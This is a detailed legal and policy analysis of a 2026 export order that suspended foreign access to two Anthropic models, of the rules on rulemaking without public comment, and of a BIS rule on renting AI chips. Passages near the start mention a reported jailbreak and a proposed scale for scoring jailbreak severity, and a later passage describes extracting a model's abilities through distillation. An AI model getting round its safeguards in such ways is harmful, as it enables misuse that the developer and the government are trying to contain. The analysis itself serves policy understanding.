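- It will give designated government partners early access to models that advance capabilities relevant to national security, along with their safeguards, and assign its own technical staff to help with the tests.
- It will notify the government quickly of significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and share its threat intelligence reports before publishing them.
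- It will set up teams for joint research with the government and provide computing power for government testing.
- It will work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for all frontier developers.

Separately, Anthropic began drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The proposal scores a jailbreak on how much it adds to what an attacker can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to turn into a real attack, and how easily others could discover it. If Anthropic's comparisons with other models are right, Amazon's finding would presumably have scored low on the first criterion. With an agreed scale, the two sides could at least have argued on 12 June about specific criteria instead of whether the jailbreak was serious.

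It is unclear how much of this Commerce demanded. Lutnick's second letter mentions a commitment to work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" but gives no details, and Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* could not establish which changes persuaded officials. Some of the promises extend cooperation that predates the dispute. But Anthropic was negotiating with two models offline and a stock market listing ahead, which gave it strong reasons to offer more than the law required.

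### The legal argument for the order

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. It cites two main sources of authority. Section 744.22(b) of the EAR lets BIS require a licence, by notice to one company, when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will serve military intelligence in certain countries, including China and Russia. A provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. To get from these texts to the order, the government needs something like the following argument:

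1. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are technology or software subject to the EAR.
2. The exclusion for published software does not apply to them.
3. A company exports a model when it lets a foreign person use it over the internet.
4. The models present an unacceptable risk of use by foreign military intelligence, or they are an emerging technology that Commerce may place under interim controls.
5. That risk or that status justifies a licence requirement for every foreign person in the world.

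**Technology.** A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run their own copy. Rozenshtein calls them the cleanest fit for export law. A foreign employee of Anthropic who works directly with the weights probably receives technology in the legal sense. But the letter applied the licence requirement to the models themselves. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) says Commerce would be treating a model, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology for the first time. The Act defines technology as information "necessary" to develop, produce or use some other item, and the EAR use the word "required". The government would therefore have to name the items for which Fable and Mythos are necessary, which the letter does not do.

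**Published software.** Section 734.7 of the EAR exempts software that has been widely disseminated. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the journal's blog, considers this a plausible argument for Anthropic, whose statement referred to a model deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The argument seems weaker than it first looks, because Anthropic let people use Fable but kept the software to itself. It also wouldn't help with Mythos 5, which only selected partners had. Anthropic would also find it harder to claim that it published the software the more firmly it insists that users never received it.

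The order is most vulnerable in its premise that access to a model is an export. For people inside the United States, the government must show a "release" of technology or source code, since that is what the deemed-export rule covers. A Fable user sends prompts and receives answers but never sees the weights, architecture or source code. When BIS revised its definitions in 2016, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The government has a similar problem with users abroad, because BIS advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that those opinions were still on the BIS website when the letter went out.

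Congress appears to have read the law the same way. In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. Its supporters would have had little need for the bill if BIS already had that power. The bill was still pending in June.

The government's best reply is probably to point to distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and trains a new model on the answers. If enough answers amount to a rough copy, access begins to resemble a transfer. Anthropic could not easily dismiss this risk, because it has complained that Chinese laboratories extract its models' abilities this way. Harvard Law Review's essay answers with an analogy from ordinary software. Programmers write source code, and computers run a translated version called object code. A skilled person can laboriously reconstruct source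 code from object code, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. By the same logic, the possibility of distilling a model should not turn every use of it into a release.

Rozenshtein proposes treating Fable's outputs as the controlled technology, which avoids the problem of release. If Fable tells a user how to build or use a hacking tool that the EAR already cover, the answer itself may be information necessary for the tool's development or use. Anthropic has clearly released that answer, so no one needs to decide whether access to the model is an export. The theory is a fairly good fit for the danger officials described but a poor fit for their letter, which doesn't mention outputs or identify any controlled tools. Most of Fable's answers have nothing to do with hacking, and the dangerous ones did not yet exist when Commerce acted. The government would have to defend the ban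 as a precaution, arguing that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers, and that defense depends on the disputed facts about the jailbreak.

**Worldwide scope.** Section 744.22 concerns military intelligence in listed countries, but the order applied equally to a hospital in Norway and an Anthropic employee from India. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities give the finding of risk some factual basis, but calls it unprecedented to use that finding against every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose. The government might say that a hostile service could easily open an account through a friendly country, though that would more obviously justify strict checks on customers than the exclusion of all foreigners.

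The statutory power over emerging technology is not tied to particular countries, so it is a better basis for a worldwide rule, but Commerce may have to follow a set procedure to use it. In a letter discussed below, four members of the House asked whether Commerce had followed an interagency and public-notice process that they believe section 4817 requires. The Act's exemption from the Administrative Procedure Act would not obviously excuse Commerce from steps the Act itself requires. The government was thus relying on one provision that is too narrow for the order and another whose procedure it may not have followed.

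Rozenshtein, writing on 15 June, a day before the letter became public, called the legal framework "facially plausible". The essay on the *Harvard Law Review*'s blog, written with access to the provisions that Commerce had cited, found that they fit poorly and concluded that the order's basis appeared "novel and uncertain". The two views are closer than these phrases suggest, because Rozenshtein was judging whether export law could cover an AI model at all, and he too thought it "far from clear" that remote use is an export. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, went further, telling Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground", partly because courts have treated published code as speech protected by the First Amendment.

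Some of these defects came from haste. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could place models above certain technical thresholds in 0Y521, a holding category in its control list for items it has not yet classified. Developers would then at least know which models are covered. But only Congress or a court can definitively settle whether remote use is an export.

### Questions from Congress and a customer's lawsuit

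On 18 June Representatives Sam Liccardo, Jay Obernolte, Scott Franklin and Ted Lieu, two Democrats and two Republicans, sent Lutnick twelve questions and asked for answers by 26 June. Their letter, Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), asks for the factual basis of the military-intelligence finding, whether Commerce had tested other companies' models against the same standard, and whether Anthropic had a chance to fix the problem first. It also asks who in the administration could restore access, and by what criteria. The EAR allow a company to apply for a licence, but neither the regulations nor Commerce's published letter specified what Anthropic would have to do to get the whole order lifted.

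Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House hearing in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks, S&P Global (2026) reported. Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI. He confirmed that the order had gone through no interagency review and said none was necessary, because is-informed letters, unlike licence applications, don't need sign-off from other departments.

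Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, challenged the order in the federal district court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). Legion is an American legal-technology company with employees in Canada. Its complaint, quoted in MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026), described Fable 5 as "integral to building and operating its platform". Legion asked the court to annul the order and signalled that it would also seek an injunction, according to The Next Web (2026). It argued that Commerce had exceeded its statutory authority and that a model and its answers are "informational materials", which Congress has shielded from controls under IEEPA.

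Legion would have had a difficult case despite the weaknesses in the government's theory. It could not use ordinary APA review, so it needed to show that regulating remote access lay entirely beyond BIS's powers. The government's reading of "export" may survive that test even if it is doubtful. The government could also have replied that the letter never barred Americans from using Fable, and that Legion's American staff lost access because Anthropic chose to disconnect everyone. Legion could have answered that the letter did cover its employees in Canada.

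No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, as its lawyers confirm in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*.

### Eighteen days without a ruling

The letter took effect about as fast as any legal instrument could. It bound Anthropic on receipt, a day after Amazon's warning reached the White House. But the shutdown was fast because Anthropic could disable the models centrally and chose to obey that evening. If Anthropic had published the weights, a letter could have stopped it from distributing more copies but could not have recalled those already on other people's computers. And because the letter restricted only foreign access, a developer able to verify its users' nationality could have kept serving Americans. An export letter would be a poor way to stop a model that was dangerous when Americans used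 it, or one that was causing harm without any user.

Commerce imposed the order at its own discretion and ended it the same way 18 days later. Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) argues that the immediate crisis had passed but the terms of the settlement needed careful scrutiny. Lutnick withdrew the controls without giving up the claim that Commerce may regulate access to a model, and the order continued to have influence after it ended. In July, Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they stayed out of the administration's voluntary review process. Other developers had already taken note. On the day of Lutnick's second letter, OpenAI released its next models to a small group of partners first, at the government's request.

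It also ended too soon for a court to test it. Even the steel seizure case took 55 days, and Legion's suit lost its purpose a week after it began. Courts can sometimes keep hearing a case about a short-lived measure if the government is likely to repeat it against the same party, but Legion did not pursue that. Commerce could send the same letter to another developer, which would probably have to disconnect its users before arguing about the meaning of "export".

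## Rules issued without prior public comment

The June letter bound only Anthropic. To bind every frontier developer at once, an agency has to write a rule, and it can skip public comment only under an exception in the Administrative Procedure Act (APA). If a company sues, the agency has to persuade a judge that the exception applied.

### The exceptions in the statute

In an emergency, agencies that skip notice and comment mostly rely on the good cause exception in 5 U.S.C. 553(b)(B). It applies when an agency finds that the procedure would be "impracticable, unnecessary, or contrary to the public interest". The agency must include this finding and brief reasons for it in the rule.

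To waive the 30-day wait before a rule takes effect, an agency needs a separate finding of good cause under section 553(d). The Congressional Research Service's *The Good Cause Exception to Notice and Comment Rulemaking* (2025) explains that a reason for waiving the wait often, but not always, justifies skipping comments too. Agencies can also invoke good cause to waive the 60-day delay for major rules.

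A different exception, in section 553(a)(1), covers rules about a military or foreign affairs function of the United States. It removes the whole procedure, including the 30-day wait, and doesn't require the agency to show urgency. It would fit a rule about foreign governments' access to American models much better than a rule about accidents in American data centres. GAO found that agencies cited this exception for only 3 of the 116 major interim final rules it reviewed from January 2013 to January 2025. BIS doesn't need it for export controls, which have their own exemption.

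### Interim final, direct final and temporary rules

An interim final rule usually takes effect the day it is published. The agency invites comments afterwards and typically promises to answer the significant ones in a final version. Until it publishes that version, the interim rule has the same force as any other regulation.

An agency issuing a direct final rule sets a future effective date and withdraws the rule if it receives adverse comments before then. Of the 12 major direct final rules in GAO's review, 11 came from the Department of Energy, under a statute on energy and water conservation standards. The procedure works for uncontroversial changes, but it would be useless against an AI developer, who could stop the rule by objecting.

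A temporary rule expires on a date set in its text. An interim final rule can also be temporary, for example by lapsing after six months. The APA doesn't expressly authorize interim or direct final rules, and a short duration doesn't exempt a rule from the requirement to propose it first. Whatever the agency calls its rule, it needs good cause or another exception to skip that step.

Agencies often issue rules without prior public comment. GAO estimated in 2012 that they had issued about 35 percent of major rules and 44 percent of other rules without a proposal between 2003 and 2010. Many of these were technical corrections or rules with a deadline set by Congress. Agencies cited good cause for 77 percent of the major rules issued without a proposal. In a 2026 study, GAO found that 128 of 1,177 major rules, or 11 percent, were issued this way, but it counted only rules that agencies had labelled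 interim final or direct final, so the lower percentage isn't evidence of a decline. GAO counted between three and ten of these rules a year before the pandemic and 45 in 2020.

Agencies often don't answer the comments they invite. In the earlier study, they asked for comments on 77 of the 123 major rules that GAO examined closely, but on 26 of those they neither replied nor issued a follow-up rule. One of the 26, which defined a pre-existing condition for health insurance, drew 4,627 comments. In the later study, agencies invited comments on all but one of the 116 interim final rules, but 64 of the 116 never led to a final rule. Some of those probably dealt with pandemic programmes that have since ended. Agencies discussed the comments in 49 of the 52 final rules they did issue. An AI developer that objects to an interim rule therefore faces about an even chance that the agency will never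 issue a final one. If the agency does, the developer has a decent chance of a reply.

### What courts accept as good cause

Courts interpret the exception narrowly. Many of the leading cases come from the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington that hears a large share of challenges to agency rules.

**Imminent harm.** An agency's best argument for skipping public comment is that people could get hurt while it waits. In January 2003 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) and the new Transportation Security Administration issued rules without comment under which the FAA would automatically suspend the licence of any pilot whom the security agency identified as a threat. Two Saudi pilots who lost their licences sued, arguing that there was no emergency because the FAA could already revoke a licence immediately. The D.C. Circuit upheld the rules in *Jifry v. Federal Aviation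 Administration* (2004). It accepted that a delay could leave dangerous pilots with valid licences, and noted that the FAA's older power was discretionary whereas the new suspensions were automatic. An agency can therefore have good cause to issue a stricter rule without comment even if it already has some power over the danger.

Financial trouble at a single company is not enough to justify issuing a rule without prior public comment. In January 2012 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) issued an interim final rule that let manufacturers sell heavy diesel engines that exceeded a pollution limit if they paid a penalty of up to $1,919 per engine. Only one manufacturer, Navistar, needed the rule. It had chosen a technology that didn't meet the limit, and it was running out of the emission credits that had kept its engines legal. Its competitors, who had spent hundreds of millions of dollars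 on compliant engines, challenged the rule in court.

In *Mack Trucks, Inc. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2012), the D.C. Circuit annulled an interim EPA rule 133 days after the agency issued it without public comment. The court found no emergency beyond the one "facing Navistar's bottom line". The EPA had also argued that the rule was only interim and that a final rule, with public comment, would follow. The court rejected both arguments because any agency could use them to excuse any interim rule. An agency that issued an exemption without public comment to keep one AI laboratory's product on the market would face the same objections.

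The *Mack Trucks* court accepted that public comment can be contrary to the public interest when announcing a rule in advance would help people evade it. The Congressional Research Service says courts applied this reasoning to oil price controls in the 1970s, because sellers could have rushed to raise prices before an announced freeze. The D.C. Circuit refused to extend it to energy construction projects, which companies plan long in advance and can't easily speed up. A ban on publishing a model's weights would be more like a price freeze than a rule on construction projects, because a laboratory could publish the weights in an afternoon.

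The agency would still need evidence that laboratories were likely to do this. Another appeals court twice rejected the government's claim that notice of new asylum rules would cause a surge at the border. In a recent D.C. Circuit dispute over truck-driving licences for foreign-domiciled drivers, summarized in the Yale Journal on Regulation, only the dissenting judge thought an expected surge of applicants probably amounted to good cause.

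An agency has to document the danger when it issues a rule without public comment. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a fund that pays for captions on telephone calls for people with hearing loss. Costs were rising sharply, and the FCC suspected that free phones from one provider, Sorenson, were attracting people who didn't need captions. In January 2013 it restricted the giveaways without public comment, explaining that the fund might otherwise run short. One commissioner calculated that the fund had paid out $70 million of the year's $128 million in the first six months.

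In *Sorenson Communications Inc. v. Federal Communications Commission* (2014), the D.C. Circuit rejected the FCC's claim that it had good cause to issue rules without prior public comment because money was running out. The judges called the situation "hardly a crisis". The FCC had not established when the money would run out, whether that would happen before a comment period could end, or that it lacked alternatives, such as temporarily collecting more from telephone companies. The judges said they would defer to the FCC's reasonable findings of fact, but not to its opinion that it had good cause. The Congressional Research Service thinks that a 2024 Supreme Court decision, *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, probably makes this the standard in all federal courts.

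**Delay.** If an agency waits too long, courts doubt that there is an emergency. They have rejected claims of good cause after delays of six to eight months, and in one case two years. The Supreme Court accepted the two months an agency spent preparing a COVID-19 vaccine rule. *Jifry* is hard to reconcile with these cases because the agencies issued the pilot rules 16 months after the attacks of September 11, 2001. The court didn't discuss the delay and relied on the agencies' concern about further attacks. Perhaps a continuing threat to national security excuses a delay that a single past event would not.

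An agency that fails to show good cause for skipping public comment can sometimes still save its policy. If it has taken comments and issued a final rule before the court decides, judges may dismiss the challenge as moot or treat the missing comment period as a harmless error. The Congressional Research Service cites a 2020 Supreme Court decision for this. In *Mack Trucks*, the EPA had promised a final rule but not yet issued it, so it couldn't save its policy this way. The FCC issued a final rule ten months before it lost to Sorenson, but Sorenson could still challenge the interim rule because the FCC had withheld payments under it.

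### Repealing rules without comment

The APA treats repealing a rule as rulemaking, so repealing one without notice and comment also requires an exception. On 9 April 2025 President Trump signed *Directing the Repeal of Unlawful Regulations* (White House, 2025), a memorandum about regulations that conflict with recent Supreme Court decisions. It directed agencies to repeal plainly unlawful regulations without notice and comment where the good-cause exception allows. The White House argued that keeping such regulations is contrary to the public interest, and that comment is unnecessary when a Supreme Court ruling requires the repeal.

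The first argument has the same weakness that the *Mack Trucks* court found in the EPA's reasoning. An agency has to show that the comment process would harm the public interest, and it can't show that just by objecting to the existing rule. The government could reply that an unlawful rule continues to do harm during the comment period. But it could make that claim about almost any rule it wanted to repeal, so the exception would no longer be narrow.

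Older cases also point against the memorandum. The D.C. Circuit held in 1982 that an agency can't skip comment just by declaring its own regulation unlawful, because the public may have something to say about whether the regulation is defective. In 2020 it allowed the Interior Department to withdraw rules without comment, but only after a court had found that the Department had issued them by the wrong procedure. No court appears to have ruled directly on the memorandum's theory. GAO wrote in August 2026 that it was not yet known how the memorandum and related measures would affect the long-term use of good cause.

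A government can neutralize a rule much faster by announcing that it won't enforce it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

BIS published the AI Diffusion Rule on 15 January 2025, five days before the Biden administration left office. The interim final rule introduced a worldwide licence requirement for advanced AI chips, with exceptions. BIS could issue it without waiting for public comments, but gave companies until 15 May to comply with most of the requirements. They needed the time because the rule affected chip sales to most of the world. The delay also gave the next administration almost four months to abandon the rule before most of it became binding.

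On 13 May, two days before the deadline, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. The text stayed in the regulations for another 18 months. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), published on 19 November, formally rescinded the rule and confirmed that BIS had never enforced it.

Disagreement over what should replace the text is a more likely reason for the delay than procedure, since BIS could have removed the text at any time without asking for comments. The law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS described the replacement as written by and at the direction of the Treasury and the National Security Council, which suggests a split within the government.

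During those 18 months, exporters had to choose between relying on the announcement and following the regulations. Most would sensibly have relied on the announcement, but it didn't repeal the rule, and new leadership at BIS could have begun enforcing the rule without writing another one. A rule in this state is awkward for an AI company to plan around, particularly if the company is building data centres that will run for years.

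Another interim final rule removed the Diffusion Rule, with 60 days for comments after the removal took effect. A future administration could stop enforcing the new rule just as quickly.

### A reporting rule after an AI accident

Suppose an AI system causes a fatal accident, and an agency responds with an interim final rule requiring AI developers to report dangerous incidents within 24 hours. Suppose a statute also lets the agency demand such reports. The agency needs that authority from Congress because good cause excuses it only from procedural requirements.

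An agency that issues the rule a week after the accident has no delay to explain, but it may lack evidence because investigators may not yet know what went wrong. It should record what it does know, such as which model was involved, who else is using it, and why something similar could happen within the next few months. The FAA could point to seven fatal accidents in nine months when an appeals court let it skip comment on helicopter safety rules. A single AI accident is weaker support, though a flaw in one model may be present in thousands of copies.

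A reporting requirement doesn't prevent accidents by itself, so the agency would have to explain how it would use the reports, for instance to warn other users of the same model within hours. A judge following *Sorenson* would also ask about alternatives. Only a few companies train frontier models, and the agency could have asked them to report voluntarily. Its case would be much stronger if one of them had refused or had concealed an earlier incident.

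The APA waives published notice when an agency names everyone a rule covers and they have actual notice of it. With so few companies to notify, officials might try to give that notice by telephone. But the *Mack Trucks* court required actual notice to be as informative as a published proposal, so vague calls wouldn't be enough.

Making the rule binding at once requires its own justification under section 553(d). Developers would need time to organize staff who can recognize a reportable incident at night or on a weekend. A grace period of several days would do the agency little harm and make the rule look more reasonable. The agency would probably win in court if it had a decent record and promptly issued a final rule.

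If the agency waited a year after the accident to issue the rule without comment, it would probably lose in court. It could have completed an ordinary rulemaking in that time at the median pace the Yackees found, and courts have rejected agencies' reasons for skipping comment after shorter delays. Its lawyers would cite *Jifry*, but they would have to show a continuing threat comparable to terrorism. The agency would have a better argument if a second accident had happened the week before, or if a test had just revealed the same flaw in a newer model, because it could say it was responding to something it hadn't known earlier.

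Even a defective rule might stay in effect for some time before a court strikes it down. The D.C. Circuit decided *Mack Trucks* quickly because it had expedited the case, but its decision in *Sorenson* came almost 17 months after the FCC issued the interim rules. To stop the reporting rule sooner, a developer would need a preliminary injunction, and a court is unlikely to see the cost of filing a few reports as irreparable harm. A stronger argument would be that the reports would reveal trade secrets, because a court can't undo a disclosure.

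## Identifying foreign cloud customers: from a 2021 order to a 2026 rule

On 19 January 2021, his last full day in office, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The order required notice and comment, and almost six years later no cloud company has to make these checks. In November 2026 the Department used an interim final rule to address a related problem, Chinese companies renting AI chips in other countries. The rule took effect four days after the Department announced it.

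### Renting chips that a company cannot buy

A cloud company rents out time on its servers. The customer sends software and data over the internet, the servers do the calculations, and the customer downloads the results. A Chinese laboratory can therefore train a model in Malaysia on chips that American exporters could not legally ship to Shanghai.

In October 2023 BIS began to require a licence for sending advanced chips to a third country "for an entity" headquartered in China. But National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) points out that the rule left open whether this applied when a Chinese company only rented the chips' computing power. Demand moved to China's neighbours, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand regularly ranked among the top ten importers of AI chips. Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia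 chips over two years, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing chips to China, which the company denies.

The 2021 order, Executive Order 13984, was about hackers. The proposed rule that followed, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), describes how hackers rent American servers, use them to steal data or spy, and quickly move to other servers. Some rent through foreign resellers who may not record their customers' identities, so investigators may be unable to get the names through a court order.

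### Three years to a proposal

Commerce had 180 days to propose a rule. It missed the deadline and then published only an advance notice asking for ideas.

| Date | Step | Months since the order |
|---|---|---|
| 19 January 2021 | Trump signs Executive Order 13984 | 0 |
| 18 July 2021 | The 180 days run out | 6 |
| 24 September 2021 | Commerce publishes the advance notice | 8 |
| 30 October 2023 | President Biden's order on AI adds large training runs | 33 |
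| 29 January 2024 | BIS publishes the proposed rule | 36 |
| 29 April 2024 | The comment period ends | 39 |
| 20 January 2025 | Trump revokes Biden's order | 48 |
| December 2026 | BIS has still not issued a final rule | 70 |

Under the proposal, every American company renting out servers would have needed a written programme for identifying its customers, which Mayer Brown (2024) compares to the checks banks have long made. It would also have had to make its foreign resellers check their own customers. The provisions on AI came from Biden's order. If a provider knew that a foreign customer could use its servers to train a large model with potential for malicious hacking, it would have had to report the customer and the training run to Commerce. Commerce would have decided which technical features qualified a model.

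The proposal would also have let Commerce order providers to refuse or restrict accounts for customers in a country from which many people used American servers for hacking, or for a particular foreign person with a record of such hacking. Commerce would have had to investigate and consult other agencies first, so this power would have been of little use in the first hours of an attack.

### Why there is still no rule

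The advance notice drew 21 comments, which the Bureau of Industry and Security summarized in its proposal. Many commenters wanted a broad definition of "provider" that would catch as much hacking as possible, while others wanted to exclude companies that offer finished software or programming tools over the internet. Those who addressed the foreign subsidiaries of American providers argued that covering them would exceed the President's order.

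Most commenters expected substantial costs. Providers normally asked a new customer for an email address and a payment method, far less than a bank needs to open an account. Some commenters doubted that the checks would work, because competent hackers know how to get around identity verification. Others warned that foreign customers would move to foreign cloud companies if Commerce could cut off their accounts. BIS responded with an exemption for providers that follow good security practices, though some commenters had opposed any exemptions.

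These disagreements probably account for part of the delay. The duties concerning foreign resellers account for more of it. Biden's order added them 25 months after the advance notice, and Commerce then had to write rules under which American companies would police their resellers' customers. Both changes of administration also slowed the work. In 2021 Trump left it to a government that had not asked for it, and when he returned in 2025 he revoked Biden's order, which removed the presidential instruction behind the training reports. He did not revoke his own 2021 order, so BIS could still finish the part on customer identification, and it does not appear to have withdrawn the proposal.

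There was also some doubt about the proposal's legal authority, because it rested on IEEPA and so needed a foreign link. A provider can't tell which of its customers are foreign without asking all of them, so the rule would have reached millions of Americans. A court might accept this as a necessary step towards regulating the foreign customers, but an objecting company could use it to challenge the rule.

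The 2021 order required Commerce to propose the rule for public comment. Without that requirement, Commerce might have saved time by skipping comment, since a rule about foreigners' access to American servers could plausibly have come under the foreign affairs exception.

### The rule of November 2026

BIS meanwhile addressed the rental of AI chips through export law. In May 2025, when it announced that it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, BIS also said that companies supplying advanced chips to a cloud provider should treat the provider's training of models for Chinese firms as a warning sign of possible weapons or military-intelligence use, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule*. The guidance did not forbid the rentals. Commerce then drafted a rule requiring permits for AI chip exports worldwide, but withdrew it in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's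 *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

The interim final rule came eighteen months after the guidance. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced it on 15 November, and it took effect when it was published on 19 November. The public can comment until 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

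Its main provision, section 744.24 of the EAR, requires a licence to ship advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the exporter knows that the centre provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to certain companies. These companies, or their ultimate parents, are headquartered in Macau or one of 22 countries under a US arms embargo, including China, Russia and Iran. The threshold for computing power is 12 million units of "aggregate total processing performance". BIS reviews applications case by case.

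Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that BIS adds up the computing power of data centres whose networks let them share resources and balance workloads "as a unified whole", even if the links are purely digital. An operator therefore can't stay under the threshold by spreading a customer's work over several linked buildings.

A data centre in Thailand needs a licence if a new rental of chips to a Chinese company takes it over the threshold, even if the chips arrived years ago. The EAR define an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user within a foreign country, and BIS treats the new rental as such a change. Whoever owns or operates the chips must get the licence, even if they had no part in importing them.

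An exporter has to find out how the data centre screens its customers, including who owns or controls them. If the centre will not or cannot provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a forbidden use unless the exporter resolves the doubt before shipping. Even when the centre does answer, "knowledge" in the EAR includes awareness of a high probability of a forbidden use. These rules give exporters good reason to insist on answers, and a data centre in Jakarta that wants more chips good reason to provide them.

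A Chinese company can't avoid the rule by hiring a firm elsewhere to train its model. Greenberg Traurig's *BIS Interim Final Rule Targets Remote Access To Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) notes that the control also covers customers who train models for the listed companies or supply models to them. BIS exempts systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, if the exporter reports the arrangement.

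Data centres that already served these companies above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". The Tech Portal cites a Reuters report of 12 November that Chinese AI companies were trying to secure overseas capacity before a rule arrived. Publishing a proposal first would have given them months more to do so. Instead, an early contract gained them at most the 90 days, unless it kept the data centre below the threshold.

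A separate provision requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, whatever their intended use. BIS considers the risk of diversion higher than normal in these countries, and the Secretary of Commerce can add others. Shipments to recipients with a headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States are exempt if the exporter sends BIS monthly reports. Those recipients are still subject to section 744.24, so an American cloud company can use the exemption to equip a data centre in Singapore but needs permission to rent large numbers of the chips to Chinese firms.

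### What the threshold means in chips

Total processing performance (TPP) measures a chip's peak speed. It is twice the number of trillions of multiply-and-add steps the chip can do per second, times the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 can do about 989.5 trillion such steps per second on 8-bit numbers:

TPP of one H100 = 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832

Chips needed = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 757.96

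A data centre therefore exceeds the threshold once it has 758 H100s. The table shows the same calculation for other hardware, using TPP values from National Law Review.

| Hardware | TPP per unit | 12,000,000 ÷ TPP | Units that exceed the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 757.96 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 573.64 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 333.33 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 222.22 | 223 |
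| Rack of 72 B200s (GB200 NVL72) | 2,592,000 | 4.63 | 5 |

A law firm estimated these values from manufacturers' figures because BIS did not convert the threshold into chips. The estimates are consistent with an earlier rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2026), which placed both the H200 and the MI325X below 21,000 TPP.

The new threshold is low by industry standards. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a single customer buy 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new threshold. WilmerHale expects the change to cover more companies.

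Renting is still easier than buying. A Chinese company needs a licence to import a single H200, but a foreign data centre can rent out 757 of them to Chinese customers without a licence, provided those customers don't use most of its capacity. BIS seems to count all of a data centre's covered customers together, so two unrelated Chinese firms renting 400 H100s each would put it over the threshold. Because TPP measures speed, 800 chips count the same whether a customer rents them for a day or a year.

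A laboratory could also rent 700 H100s from each of several unconnected operators. It would have trouble training one large model this way, because the chips must exchange data constantly, and connecting the sites might make them count as linked data centres. But it could run many copies of a finished model on them, since the copies don't have to exchange data.

### Does BIS have the authority?

The BIS opinions that weakened the case for the Anthropic letter are also a problem for this rule. In the first, from January 2009, BIS concluded that the service of providing computing capacity is not subject to the EAR, and cloud companies based their compliance on that opinion.

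The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS require licences and impose penalties when foreigners use controlled technology remotely. BIS was "not authorized" to do so, according to a summary of the 2024 version of the bill in EIN Presswire's *H.R. 8152, Remote Access Security Act*. The current version, H.R. 2683, passed the House by 369 votes to 22, according to Wise (2026), *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. Two Republican and two Democratic senators sponsor the Senate version. The Senate had not passed it by 17 November, according to ABP Live's *Nvidia Warns Customers Of Legal Trouble Over China's Access To AI Chips*, and the bill will lapse if Congress doesn't finish it before the current session ends on 3 January 2027.

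BIS had supported the bill, and WilmerHale infers that the agency thought it needed a new statute. The firm also finds it unclear whether existing law supports every part of the November rule.

The government can answer that it is regulating chips, which are plainly subject to the EAR, and that export controls have always depended on what the buyer will do with the goods. This argument works well for new shipments, since BIS can refuse the chips if an exporter knows that a data centre will serve a Chinese laboratory, without claiming any power over cloud services. The argument is much weaker for chips already installed. When a new customer logs in, the owner, building and hardware stay the same, and BIS has to describe a service it once called unregulated as a transfer of the hardware.

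The 90-day provision is weaker still, because a data centre that served Chinese customers before the rule may not have changed its use of the chips. WilmerHale notes that BIS did not identify which prohibition the new licence would lift for such a centre. Most operators may comply anyway to avoid losing future chip supplies.

BIS has also reinterpreted its October 2023 rule. It now maintains that the rule already required a licence where a Chinese company was the exclusive or primary user of a foreign data centre, meaning it used more than half of the computing power. Companies that broke the rule under this reading "should submit a voluntary self-disclosure". Morrison Foerster considers BIS's claims about past deployments contestable. A company facing a penalty for a 2024 rental could reasonably argue, citing BIS's own published advice, that it had not been warned. ABP Live cites a CNBC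 report that Nvidia has already indicated it won't sell chips to customers who rent more than half of them to Chinese companies.

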